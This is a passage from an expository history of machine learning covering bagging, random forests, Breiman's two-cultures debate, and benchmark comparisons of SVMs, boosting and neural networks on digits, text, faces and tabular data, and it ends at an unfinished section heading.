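In boosting, each new tree depends on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Breiman showed that an ensemble can also work well when no tree depends on any other. Both of his methods train each tree on a randomly altered version of the same problem and combine the trees' votes. Bagging alters only the training set, while random forests also restrict the tests that a tree may use at each branch.

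### Unstable trees

If two tests for the top of a decision tree are almost equally good, adding or removing a few training examples can change which one is chosen. The examples then fall into different groups, and the later tests change too. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, reported that removing a random 2–3% of the training examples could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Neural networks had the same problem. When he trained a small one 100 times from different starting weights, it ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test errors.

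Breiman called such methods unstable and used the instability to improve them. Suppose we could draw many training sets, train a tree on each, and average the predictions. If the true value for some input is 10 and two trees predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, or 10 on average. The average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The difference of 9 is the variance of the two predictions. This difference equals the variance for any number of trees, so averaging helps most when the trees disagree most.

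Voting on labels is less safe. Suppose 90% of the examples with a given input are positive, and 60% of the trees predict "positive". A randomly chosen tree is right 58% of the time, while the majority vote is right 90% of the time. But if only 40% of the trees predict "positive", a single tree is right 42% of the time and the vote only 10%. Voting therefore improves a method that usually favours the more likely label, but it can make a bad method worse.

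### Bagging

In practice there is only one training set. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, imitated new ones with the bootstrap, a technique that Bradley Efron had introduced to measure the uncertainty of statistical estimates. "Bagging" is short for "bootstrap aggregating", and it works as follows:

1. Draw ℓ examples at random from the ℓ training examples, putting each one back before the next draw.
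2. Train a tree on this resample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are B trees.
4. For a new input, average the trees' predictions, or take a majority vote if they are labels.

The probability that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/ℓ)^ℓ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37, unless ℓ is very small. Each resample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them several times. A resample of the 7,291 postal digits contains about 4,600 different pictures. A reader of an early draft thought this wasted data, so Breiman tried resamples twice as large, but accuracy did not improve.

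With 50 trees, bagging lowered the test error on pictures of capital letters from 12.6% to 6.4%. On an artificial problem called waveform, where the lowest possible error is 14%, the error fell from 29.1% to 19.3%, which removed about two thirds of the avoidable error. On medical records for diabetes, it fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%. Breiman suspected that little further improvement was possible there, since the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had an error of 22.3%.

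His result for heart-attack patients, a drop from 4.9% to 2.8%, is less trustworthy. To balance the classes, he had put nine copies of every patient who died into the data before splitting it at random, so nearly all the deaths in the test set also had copies in the training set.

Bagging did not improve the nearest-neighbour method. On all six datasets that Breiman tried, the error was the same with and without bagging, to the last decimal place. The nearest training example is in about 63% of the resamples, so with many resamples its label almost always wins the vote.

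### Why the correlation between trees matters

Breiman found little benefit in growing more than 25 trees. On the waveform data, the error was 21.8% with 10 trees, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with either 50 or 100.

The reason is that the trees are not independent. Let σ² be the variance of one tree's prediction for a given input and ρ the correlation between the predictions of two trees. Both describe what would happen if we repeated the whole procedure with new training sets. The variance of the sum of B predictions consists of B variances of σ² and B(B − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by B² gives the variance of the average:

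ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Only the second term shrinks as trees are added. With σ² = 1, B = 100 and an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the variance is 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307. Growing 1,000 trees instead of 100 lowers it only to 0.3007, while reducing ρ to 0.1 with the same 100 trees lowers it to 0.109. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook chapter *Random Forests* describes correlations of 0.05 or lower as typical for bootstrapped trees, but the first term still limits how far adding trees can reduce the variance.

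### Random forests

Bagged trees tend to be alike because they all choose from the same tests. If one input is much more informative than the others, almost every tree will use it near the top. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, made the trees less alike by adding a random choice to bagging. At every branch, the program picks F of the d inputs at random and finds the best test using only those inputs. It grows each tree to full size without pruning.

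Breiman tried F = 1 and F of about log₂ d + 1, and the two error rates usually differed by less than one percentage point. A common default for classification today is √d. A small F also saves time. On the postal digits, growing 100 trees with F = 1 took four minutes on a 250 MHz Macintosh, while AdaBoost took almost three hours.

Others had already used random choices of this kind. Tin Kam Ho's "random subspace" method gave each tree its own random subset of the inputs. Breiman said his own ideas began with the work of Yali Amit and Donald Geman, who wanted to read handwriting. They defined many thousands of small geometric features, such as arrangements of edges, and chose the one to use at each branch from a random 100 of them. Breiman reports that more than 1,000 of their shallow trees, trained on 100,000 digits, had an error of 0.7% on another 50,000. Breiman's version didn't need features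 designed for the problem.

The resampling also lets users estimate the risk, and so choose F, without holding back any labelled examples. Each example is missing from about 37% of the resamples, and only the trees grown on those resamples vote on it. The share of examples misclassified this way is the out-of-bag estimate of the risk. Breiman cites earlier experiments of his in which this estimate was as accurate as a test set of the same size as the training set. It tends to be slightly too high, because each vote uses only about a third of the trees, but this matters little once there are enough trees.

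Out-of-bag examples can also show which inputs a forest relies on. The program randomly shuffles the values of one input among these examples and measures how much the error rises. Breiman tried this with a forest that classified 435 members of the US Congress as Republicans or Democrats by their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest using that issue alone did about as well as one using all 16.

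An input can rank high in importance and still add little to a forest that already uses a related input. In the diabetes data, input 2 was the most important, followed by 8 and 6. A forest with input 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding input 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, because inputs 2 and 8 carry much of the same information. Adding input 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%.

### Strength and correlation

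Breiman also proved a bound on the error of a large forest. For two classes, the strength s is the average margin of the trees' vote on new data. The forest is wrong only if the margin is zero or less, which puts it at least s below its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance of the margin divided by s². A single tree scores +1 or −1 on each example, and the variance of these scores averages at most 1 − s². Averaging many trees multiplies this by ρ, here the average correlation between two trees' scores over new examples. So, if s is positive,

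risk ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s².

If the trees are right 80% of the time, their strength s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The bound is then 0.53 when the correlation ρ is 0.3, and 0.18 when ρ is 0.1. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, but saw it as a guide to what to aim for, as VC bounds are. Here the aim is accurate trees that make different mistakes. Choosing inputs at random makes each tree less accurate but also less like the others.

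He tested this trade-off on artificial data with ten classes, 1,000 training examples and 1,000 yes-or-no inputs that each carried very little information. The lowest possible error was 1.0%. The bounds below follow from his estimates of strength and correlation.

| Inputs tried at each branch | Average error of one tree | Strength | Correlation | Bound | Test error of forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
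| 1 | 80% | 0.07 | 0.012 | 2.5 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.8 | 2.8% |

Trees that are wrong 60% of the time can form a forest that is wrong less than 3% of the time. The bound is useless as a guarantee, but it ranks the three forests correctly. On sonar signals, Breiman found that the strength of the trees stopped rising at about four inputs per branch, while the correlation between them kept growing. The test error rose slowly beyond about eight inputs.

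### Comparison with AdaBoost

Breiman ran random forests and AdaBoost on 19 datasets and used the out-of-bag estimate to choose between his two values of F. The table combines some of these results with those from his bagging paper, which used different random splits of the smaller datasets.

| Dataset | Single tree | Bagging | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (artificial) | 29.1% | 19.3% | 17.2% | 17.8% |
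| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 11.2% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 23.6% | 20.6% | 22.0% |
| Letters | 12.6% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.6% | 8.8% |

The forest had the lower error on 12 of the 19 datasets and AdaBoost on seven. Four of those 12 datasets were artificial, so on real data the forest did better on eight and AdaBoost on seven. AdaBoost also combined only 50 trees on most datasets, compared with 100 for the forest, and might have improved with more. Breiman's claim that forests are about as accurate as AdaBoost seems fair, but the results do not show that they are better. On the postal digits, the forest's error was 6.3% and AdaBoost's was 6.2%, both well above the 4.3% of Cortes and Vapnik's SVM.

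Forests had a clearer advantage when some labels were wrong. Breiman changed 5% of the training labels at random in nine datasets. AdaBoost's error rose by 43% of its previous value on the breast cancer data and by 49% on the congressional votes data, while the forest's rose by 2% and 6%. Unlike AdaBoost, a forest doesn't give extra weight to examples that its trees misclassify. But the noise had little effect on AdaBoost on two datasets with more than two classes.

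### Control without a limit on capacity

In SRM, the user accepts some training errors to keep capacity low. A random forest has no such limit on capacity, and each tree keeps branching until it fits its resample. The whole forest usually fits the training set perfectly too, because most trees were trained on any given example. The VC bound is useless for such a flexible method, and the training error does not reveal overfitting. Averaging controls overfitting instead, because a mislabelled example may affect predictions close to it, but farther away the trees that fit it are usually outvoted. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) attributes the success of forests to this combination of a perfect fit and averaging, and notes that the method does not minimise any loss over the whole ensemble.

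Breiman wrote that forests do not overfit, because by the law of large numbers their error settles at a limit as trees are added. Adding trees does not cause overfitting, but as Hastie and colleagues point out, even a forest with a very large number of trees may overfit if the trees are too deep. In their experience, growing trees to full size seldom raises the error much. Forests have more trouble when nearly all the inputs are irrelevant. With two useful inputs and 150 useless ones, a branch that chooses among F = 12 randomly drawn inputs has only a 15% chance of having a useful one among them, and in their simulation of this case gradient boosting did much better.

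The variance formula may not fully explain why random forests are accurate. Averaging leaves the systematic error, or bias, of the individual trees unchanged, but Breiman thought forests were so accurate that they must reduce bias too. *Randomization as Regularization* (2019) rejects this idea and credits the reduction in variance alone. *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (2024) defends Breiman's idea for data with little noise, where choosing inputs at random can help trees find patterns that bagging misses.

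### Are forests consistent?

Breiman's theorems describe what happens as the number of trees grows, but they do not establish that forests are consistent, meaning that their risk approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the number of training examples grows. Biau, Devroye and Lugosi (2008), in *Consistency of Random Forests and Other Averaging Classifiers*, proved consistency for a much simpler forest that chooses the leaf to split, the input and the position of the cut at random, without using the labels. The number of cuts must grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of examples, so that the regions shrink while the number of examples in a typical region still grows.

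They also showed that Breiman's own forest is not consistent for every distribution. Averaging can, however, make an inconsistent method consistent. For example, bagging makes the nearest-neighbour rule consistent if the resamples are small enough, because most resamples then omit the nearest example and the vote includes many different neighbours.

In *Consistency of random forests* (2015), Scornet, Biau and Vert studied a method closer to the one people use. Their trees choose tests by looking at the outputs, as Breiman's do, but predict numbers and train on samples drawn without replacement. Their consistency theorem assumes that the true function is a sum of continuous functions of one input each, and that the number of leaves grows more slowly than the sample. For fully grown trees, Scornet, Biau and Vert needed a further condition that they could not show to hold in general.

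The sampling is essential for some forests. Tang, Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *When do random forests fail?* that forests can be inconsistent if every tree uses all the data, or if each uses far too little. More recent theorems cover more of the variants in use. *Consistency of Random Forest Type Algorithms under a Probabilistic Impurity Decrease Condition* (Blum, Hiabu and colleagues, 2023) covers several methods that choose tests with extra randomness. *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) covers common resampling schemes for "honest" trees, which use separate data to determine the branches and the predictions. Practitioners had relied on forests for years before most of these proofs existed.

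### The two cultures

Breiman had learned to trust test sets outside the university. He gave up an academic post in probability theory and worked as a consultant for 13 years before joining Berkeley in 1980. In one consulting project, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. Standard statistical methods were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length. He built a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectra, and its accuracy was about 95%. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

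*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* was Breiman's answer to this attitude. One culture assumes that the data came from a particular kind of random process, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and estimates the parameters of that process. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to this culture. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on new data.

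He argued against relying on assumed models. Conclusions drawn from a model are about the model, and they may be wrong if it describes nature badly. The usual checks often miss this. In a simulated problem with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear. Many different models may also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, and several of these choices may give almost the same error but suggest different explanations.

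Breiman argued that an accurate black box could be more informative than a simple model. His example was 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced this to 17.4% and a random forest to 12.3%. The regression coefficients pointed to two measurements that, used together without the others, gave an error of 22.9%. The forest pointed to two different measurements, either of which gave 14.3% by itself. The example is a good warning against interpreting a model that predicts badly, but the difference between 17.4% and 12.3% is only about eight patients.

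The British statistician David Cox replied that he would start with a scientific question rather than with data. He accepted that a black box might be best for short-term economic or flood forecasts. But people often need to predict outcomes under conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-rays by 10%. That requires some understanding of the underlying process. Efron thought prediction alone was "only occasionally sufficient". He wrote that the post office needs only prediction from a digit reader, but the hepatitis study was also meant to improve medical understanding. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them.

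In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox that a simple model can be best when there is little relevant data. But he insisted that the more accurately a model predicts, the more we can trust it about which inputs matter. Twenty years later, Robert Kass, in *The Two Cultures*, still sided mostly with Cox and Efron and called Breiman's essay "an odd combination of wise and narrow-minded".

Cox's objection also applies to Vapnik's theory, which assumes a single fixed distribution. Vapnik and Breiman both wanted to predict well without first identifying the process behind the data. Vapnik reached this position through theorems about small samples, and Breiman through consulting. Breiman praised Vapnik's bounds for leading to the SVM, but he had no comparable theory for his own ensembles, and he titled one section of a 2000 paper "My kingdom for some good theory".

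## Did the new methods predict better than neural networks?

The theory behind SVMs, boosting and random forests did not show that any of them would make fewer mistakes than a neural network, so researchers had to test the methods on the same data. Bell Labs was well placed to do this because the people who had developed the convolutional network and the SVM worked in the same department. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995), LeCun, Jackel and nine colleagues, including Vapnik, compared both methods with several others on handwritten digits.

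### Digits at Bell Labs

The team needed a larger test set because the postal digits had too few test examples to rank classifiers with error rates around 3%. With MNIST's 10,000 test digits, the uncertainty in each error rate was about 0.1 percentage points. The times below are for a Sparc 10 workstation.

| Method | Test error | Training time (days) | Time to read one digit (seconds) | Memory (megabytes) |
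|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.4% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.4% | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| LeNet 1 | 1.7% | 3 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Fully connected network | 1.6% | 7 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Tangent distance | 1.1% | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| SVM with slack variables | 1.1% | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 | 0.03 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Boosted LeNet 4 | 0.7% | 35 | about 0.05 | 0.21 |

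The three LeNets are convolutional networks with about 3,000, 17,000 and 60,000 free parameters. Tangent distance is a nearest-neighbour method that ignores small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness when it compares images. The boosted classifier combines three copies of LeNet 4 using Schapire's original boosting method. The team's chart lists the boosted classifier's reading time as 0.5 seconds, but this seems to be a misprint, because the team also wrote that it needed only about 1.75 times as much computation as a single LeNet 4. The increase was this small because the first network's output usually had high enough confidence that the program did not need the other two.

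The boosted network misclassified about 70 test digits and the SVM about 110, a larger difference than chance would explain. But the comparison was uneven, because the two best networks also trained on extra digits, which the team made by shifting, stretching, rotating and skewing the originals. Boosting could not have worked without them, because a first network with a 1% error rate makes only about 600 mistakes on 60,000 new digits, too few to train the second.

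LeNet 4 by itself, which had no extra digits, tied with the SVM. Both also had to set aside 1.8% of the digits as doubtful to bring the error on the rest down to 0.5%, a measure that can matter more to a bank or a post office.

The SVM clearly beat the fully connected network, with an error rate of 1.1% against 1.6%. For most users this was the more relevant comparison, because neither method uses any knowledge of the geometry of images. An SVM user could match LeNet 4 by choosing a standard kernel, even though the Bell Labs group had worked on convolutional networks for years.

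How the team prepared the pictures mattered more than any of these differences. The team gave the fully connected network digits that a program had already straightened. When LeCun's group later trained a network with the same number of hidden units on ordinary MNIST digits, its error was 4.7%.

The SVM's main drawback was that, with about 25,000 stored examples, it ran more than 60 times slower than LeNet 4 and took up about 160 times as much memory. The SVM trained faster, in 10 days instead of 14, but the team considered training time "almost irrelevant to the customer". Networks were also easier to build into a system that reads whole zip codes. Such a system has to find where one digit ends and the next begins, and a network could learn to reject badly cut pieces while it learned to recognise digits.

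Competition from the new methods also improved the networks. LeNet 1 was the best classifier at Bell Labs for a long time, until the SVM, tangent distance and a local learning method by Bottou and Vapnik overtook it. The team then looked for a better network. Using Vapnik's ideas, they measured how training and test error changed with the number of examples, estimated the capacity of different machines from this, and concluded that MNIST required more capacity than LeNet 1 had. This led to LeNet 4 and LeNet 5. Vapnik also co-authored a forecast that the networks' advantage in speed and memory would become more striking as training sets grew.

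### Better data or a better method?

An SVM can learn from distorted digits too. A "virtual" SVM first trains in the usual way, then adds distorted copies of its support vectors and trains again. Distorting only the support vectors keeps the training problem to a manageable size. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) listed the virtual SVM's error on MNIST as 0.6%, lower than that of any earlier method in its table, and reported 0.4% for its own convolutional network. Simard and Platt knew the competition well, since Simard had taken part in the 1995 comparison and Platt had invented SMO, the fast training method for SVMs.

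Their simple network had two convolutional layers, 100 hidden units and no weight decay, which had not helped on held-out digits. Their more important innovation was a new way to distort the training digits. The older "affine" distortions shift, stretch, rotate or skew the whole picture. An "elastic" distortion moves every pixel by a random amount, after smoothing these movements so that neighbouring pixels move together and multiplying them by a constant, which bends the digit as if the writer's hand had wobbled.

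We can combine these results with those from 1995 to separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of the method. The 1995 results supply the first column for the convolutional network (LeNet 4) and the SVM.

| Method | Original digits | With affine distortions | With elastic distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
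| SVM | 1.1% | 0.6% | Not tested |

Distorted digits removed more than half the errors of both kinds of network. With the same kind of data, a convolutional network made 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points fewer errors than a fully connected one. The SVM tied with the convolutional network in both columns where we can compare them. (Simard and colleagues also listed an ordinary SVM at 1.4%. They labelled its training data "affine", probably by mistake, since the distorted copies are what distinguish a virtual SVM from an ordinary one.)

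The network's final error rate of 0.4%, against 0.6% for the SVM, is a difference of about 20 digits out of 10,000, and the network was trained on a kind of distortion that the SVM was not, so the result does not show that the network was the better method. But networks could use extra data with less computation. A network can train on new distortions of every digit without getting larger, as Simard and colleagues pointed out, whereas an SVM tends to gain support vectors and slow down.

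### Text

SVMs had their clearest early success with text. In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (1998), Joachims used them to assign Reuters news stories to 90 topics, with 9,603 stories for training and 3,299 for testing. Each story became a list of 9,962 numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, based on how often the word occurred in the story and ignoring word order. A separate SVM for each topic decided whether a story belonged to it.

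For any given topic, most stories fall outside it, so a classifier that always answers "no" would have a low error rate. Joachims therefore measured precision, the share of stories assigned to a topic that really belong to it, and recall, the share of the topic's stories that the classifier finds. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The score is their shared value at the threshold where they are equal.

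The SVM with a Gaussian kernel scored 86.4%. Rocchio, a popular method from information retrieval, scored 79.9%, and naive Bayes, which treats the words in a story as independent once the topic is known, scored 72.0%. A nearest-neighbour method came closest to the SVM, but the SVM did better on 63 of the 90 topics and tied on 19. Joachims also sorted medical abstracts into 23 groups of diseases, using 10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The SVM scored 66.0% and nearest neighbours 59.1%, and the SVM did better in all 23 groups.

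The comparison gave the older methods an advantage, because Joachims reported their results with whichever settings worked best on the test set. For the SVM, he chose the kernel's degree or width that gave the lowest estimate of the VC dimension. People rarely used Vapnik's theory to choose settings in practice, but here it worked about as well as the best fixed setting.

Joachims argued that text suits SVMs because even rare words carry some information. He ranked the words by how informative they were about one topic, and a naive Bayes classifier trained only on the lowest-ranked words still did much better than guessing. A good classifier should therefore use thousands of words, which an SVM can do without overfitting if the margin is large. Joachims also noted that a hyperplane could perfectly separate each disease group from the other abstracts. This is not very surprising, because a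 hyperplane in 15,561 dimensions, one for each word, can usually fit any labels on 10,000 abstracts.

Joachims showed that SVMs categorized text better than the methods most people used, but he did not compare them with neural networks. *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization*, a Microsoft study also from 1998, mentions two earlier papers that had used neural networks for this task.

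Gene-expression data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each patient, suit SVMs for similar reasons. With 60 patients, the kernel matrix has only 3,600 entries, however many genes there are, so training is very fast. SVMs became popular in this field, but accuracy is hard to compare on such small samples. If the test set has 30 patients, one mistake changes the error rate by more than three percentage points.

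### Faces

Boosting competed directly with a neural network in face detection. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), Viola and Jones looked for faces by examining millions of small square windows in a set of photographs. Their features were simple, such as the total brightness of one rectangle minus that of the rectangle next to it. A 24-by-24-pixel window has more than 180,000 such features. Each weak classifier compared one feature with a threshold, and AdaBoost chose which features to use. The first feature it chose compares the brightness of the eyes with that of the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter.

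Two ideas made the detector fast. The first was to compute, for every pixel, the sum I of all pixels above it and to its left. The sum over any rectangle is then

I(bottom right) − I(top right) − I(bottom left) + I(top left),

which takes four look-ups whatever the rectangle's size. The second was to arrange 38 boosted classifiers in a cascade. A window counts as a face only if it passes all of them, and the program drops it at the first "no". A classifier with just two features can reject 60% of the windows without faces while keeping every face in a validation set. The whole cascade has 6,061 features, but the average window in the test needed only ten.

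Viola and Jones trained the detector on 4,916 faces from the web and their mirror images, and tested it on 130 photographs containing 507 faces. They compared it with a neural-network detector by Rowley, Baluja and Kanade. The table shows the share of faces each detector found for a given number of false detections.

| False detections | Boosted cascade | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 83.2% |
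| 31 | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 95 | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| 167 | 93.9% | 90.1% |

The network was better when false detections had to be very rare, and boosting was better otherwise. At 31 false detections, the difference was only about 12 faces, and the two detectors were trained on different pictures, so this is weak evidence about accuracy. But the boosted cascade was much faster. It processed 15 small images per second on an ordinary PC, about 15 times faster than the network, which Viola and Jones believed to be the fastest detector before theirs.

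### Comparisons across many problems

A single dataset can favour one method by accident, so broader comparisons are more informative. *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) tested ten methods, including SVMs, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests, on 11 datasets. It used eight measures of performance and 5,000 training examples for each problem. The datasets averaged about 50 inputs, and none had more than 200. Boosted trees did best overall and random forests came second, so neural networks were third at best.

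Which method predicted better depended on what the user wanted. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2005), an earlier study of seven problems, found that neural networks and bagged trees gave the most reliable probabilities. SVMs and boosted trees gave poor ones until a further step corrected their outputs. A doctor who needed to know how likely a disease was therefore had a reason to prefer a neural network to an SVM.

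Two years after the large comparison, Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina tested methods on 11 problems with 761 to 685,569 inputs (*An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, 2008). They used three measures instead of the original eight, which had given largely similar results, and no longer limited the training sets to 5,000 examples. They divided each method's result by that of the median method. Random forests had the highest average, 1.010, followed by neural networks at 1.004 and boosted trees and SVMs, both at 1.003. Boosted trees were the best choice for problems with up to about 4,000 inputs but fell behind on problems with more.

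Caruana and colleagues resampled the 11 problems 20,000 times to see how much this order depended on the choice of problems. Forests came first in 73% of the resamples, while the other three methods were practically tied for second. The networks were neither first nor second on any measure, but they did well on all three. They were very small, with at most 32 hidden units.

Some of these problems involved text, so the results help answer the question Joachims had left open. Judging by the scores, the SVM had an error of 2.5% on articles from internet discussion groups, and the network 3.0%. On spam, the SVM had an error of 2.4% and the network 2.1%. If networks were worse than SVMs at classifying text by its words, the difference was small.

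### Tables of mixed data

Boosted trees kept their lead over neural networks longest on tables, such as bank or hospital records, where the columns mix numbers and categories. Neural networks have caught up on this kind of data only recently. Unlike the pixels of a picture, the columns of a table have no natural arrangement that a convolutional network could use.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) kept only 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from earlier benchmarks. Many of the others were duplicates, were not really tables, or did not come from a real prediction task. The researchers tested 16 models, none of them an SVM, and ranked them by Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. When they tuned each method and averaged several versions of it, the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees. On small datasets, a new kind of network, the tabular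 foundation model, did best.

Ordinary networks learn each table from scratch. TabPFN, a leading tabular foundation model, trains in advance on artificial tables. The user then gives it the labelled rows of a real table together with the unlabelled ones, and it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. TabPFN's designers built their assumptions about real tables (in Bayesian terms, the prior) into the program that generates the artificial ones.

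The current version is from September 2026. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the other leading methods on the 51 TabArena datasets, and the table shows some of the results. LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are gradient boosting programs, and RealMLP is a fully connected network. All four are tuned, and each combines several versions of its model.

| Method | Elo rating | Training time per 1,000 rows (seconds) |
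|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 2 |
| RealMLP | 1474 | 2,951 |
| LightGBM | 1404 | 417 |
| CatBoost | 1394 | 1,346 |
| XGBoost | 1352 | 693 |

TabPFN-3.5 leads LightGBM by 462 points, so it should win about 93% of comparisons between the two. A slower version, which does more computation for each table, scores 1910. Several rival foundation models are also well ahead of boosted trees. The scientific advisers of Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, include LeCun and Bernhard Schölkopf, who has worked with Vapnik.

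*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, a 2026 comparison, reports similar results from banking. The previous version, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and on six of seven for predicting how much the lender then loses.

TabArena's test rows are random samples from the same table as the training rows, as Vapnik's theory assumes. Users often need predictions for next year, or for a hospital not in the training data. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled 142 datasets, many of which require this kind of prediction. The foundation models available early in 2026 did well with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned boosted trees and ordinary networks did better on larger tables and on new groups, such as new hospitals.

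TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first on this benchmark too. It still trails on large tables, on new groups and on predictions for later dates, but the best method in all three cases is a tuned fully connected network. Jäger and colleagues found that on tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on new groups and later dates. Boosted trees can be the better choice when predictions must be very fast. A single tuned CatBoost model takes 0.04 seconds for 1,000 rows, about a tenth of the time TabPFN-3.5 needs.

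### Where accuracy was a good reason to switch

Until about 2025, accuracy was a good reason to prefer boosted trees or random forests to neural networks for ordinary tables of data. SVMs had less of this advantage and have dropped out of the main benchmarks for such data.

An SVM was a sensible choice for text and gene-expression data because it could handle thousands of inputs and needed little tuning. There is little evidence that it was more accurate than a neural network. The best-known experiment on text did not include a neural network, and later tests found only small differences between the two methods.

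For images, the SVM was a good reason to give up fully connected networks but not convolutional ones, which were just as accurate on the same digits and much faster to use.

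## How far did researchers abandon neural networks, and why?

Researchers had little reason to drop convolutional networks on grounds of accuracy, yet even LeCun, who had built the best ones, stopped working on neural networks around 1996 and did not start again until 2002. LeCun told Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning* that other methods had taken over the field and made neural networks a "topic of mockery". Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* summarises another interview, in which he called the period a black one. LeCun's own methods had fallen out of favour, so we should check his memories against what researchers published.

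### Titles, citations and mentions

In 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), the main conference for this research, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Papers were more likely to be accepted if their titles included "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" (diagrams that link uncertain quantities by probabilities) or "variational methods" (which replace a probability calculation that is too hard with an easier approximate one). Simard and colleagues reported this in 2003 as a sign of how far neural networks had fallen out of favour.

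They gave no figures, and the correlation may reflect prejudice among reviewers or weaker papers on neural networks. Titles reflect fashion as well as content. LeCun told Mitchell that he and his allies later adopted the name "deep learning" partly because people laughed at "neural nets". Someone who submitted a paper in 2000 could have kept neural networks out of the title for the same reason.

Citation counts cover far more papers, but the best-known ones compare neural networks with symbolic AI rather than with SVMs. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, collected 106,278 "connectionist" publications and 65,522 "symbolic" ones from the Web of Science database and plotted how often researchers cited the first group relative to the second. The symbolic group covers expert systems, logic programming and similar work, and SVMs are in neither group. The ratio would therefore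 have risen even if researchers had been leaving neural networks for SVMs, as long as they were leaving expert systems faster.

Another problem is that the search terms include "artificial neural network", "perceptron" and words beginning with "backprop", but not "neural network" by itself. The search might therefore miss a typical paper from 1995, but it includes almost any recent paper that mentions deep learning.

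The record is more detailed for computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. In *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the full text of 7,397 papers from the field's main annual conference, covering 1979 to 2020. They linked two algorithms whenever the same paper mentioned both, and ranked the algorithms in four ways. The simplest measure is the number of other algorithms each one is linked to. The table shows which came first on that measure.

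| Years | Most widely linked algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1979–1996 | Various formal grammars |
| 1997–2000 | Maximum likelihood, dynamic programming, then hidden Markov models |
| 2001–2003 | Maximum entropy |
| 2004 | SVM |
| 2005–2007 | Maximum entropy |
| 2008–2015 | SVM |
| 2016 | Recurrent neural network |
| 2017–2019 | Long short-term memory (LSTM) |
| 2020 | BERT |

A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of words or sounds as the visible output of a series of hidden states. Maximum entropy is a form of logistic regression. The models in the last three rows are neural networks. A recurrent network passes information from one step of a sequence to the next, and LSTM is a version that can retain it for many steps. BERT is a large network that Google trained in advance on text.

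SVMs first appeared at this conference in 2000, in work on a single task. By 2004 researchers were using them for many others, including parsing sentences, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and writing summaries. Their scores peaked that year, but they ranked first on all four measures from 2008 to 2015. These measures count mentions, so papers that used an SVM only as a baseline for comparison helped keep it at the top. Wang and colleagues think such papers were common after deep learning arrived.

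The table also shows that SVMs took over from grammars and probabilistic models in this field, not from neural networks, which had never been central to it. No neural network appears among the three strongest links of any year before 2014.

### When the shift happened

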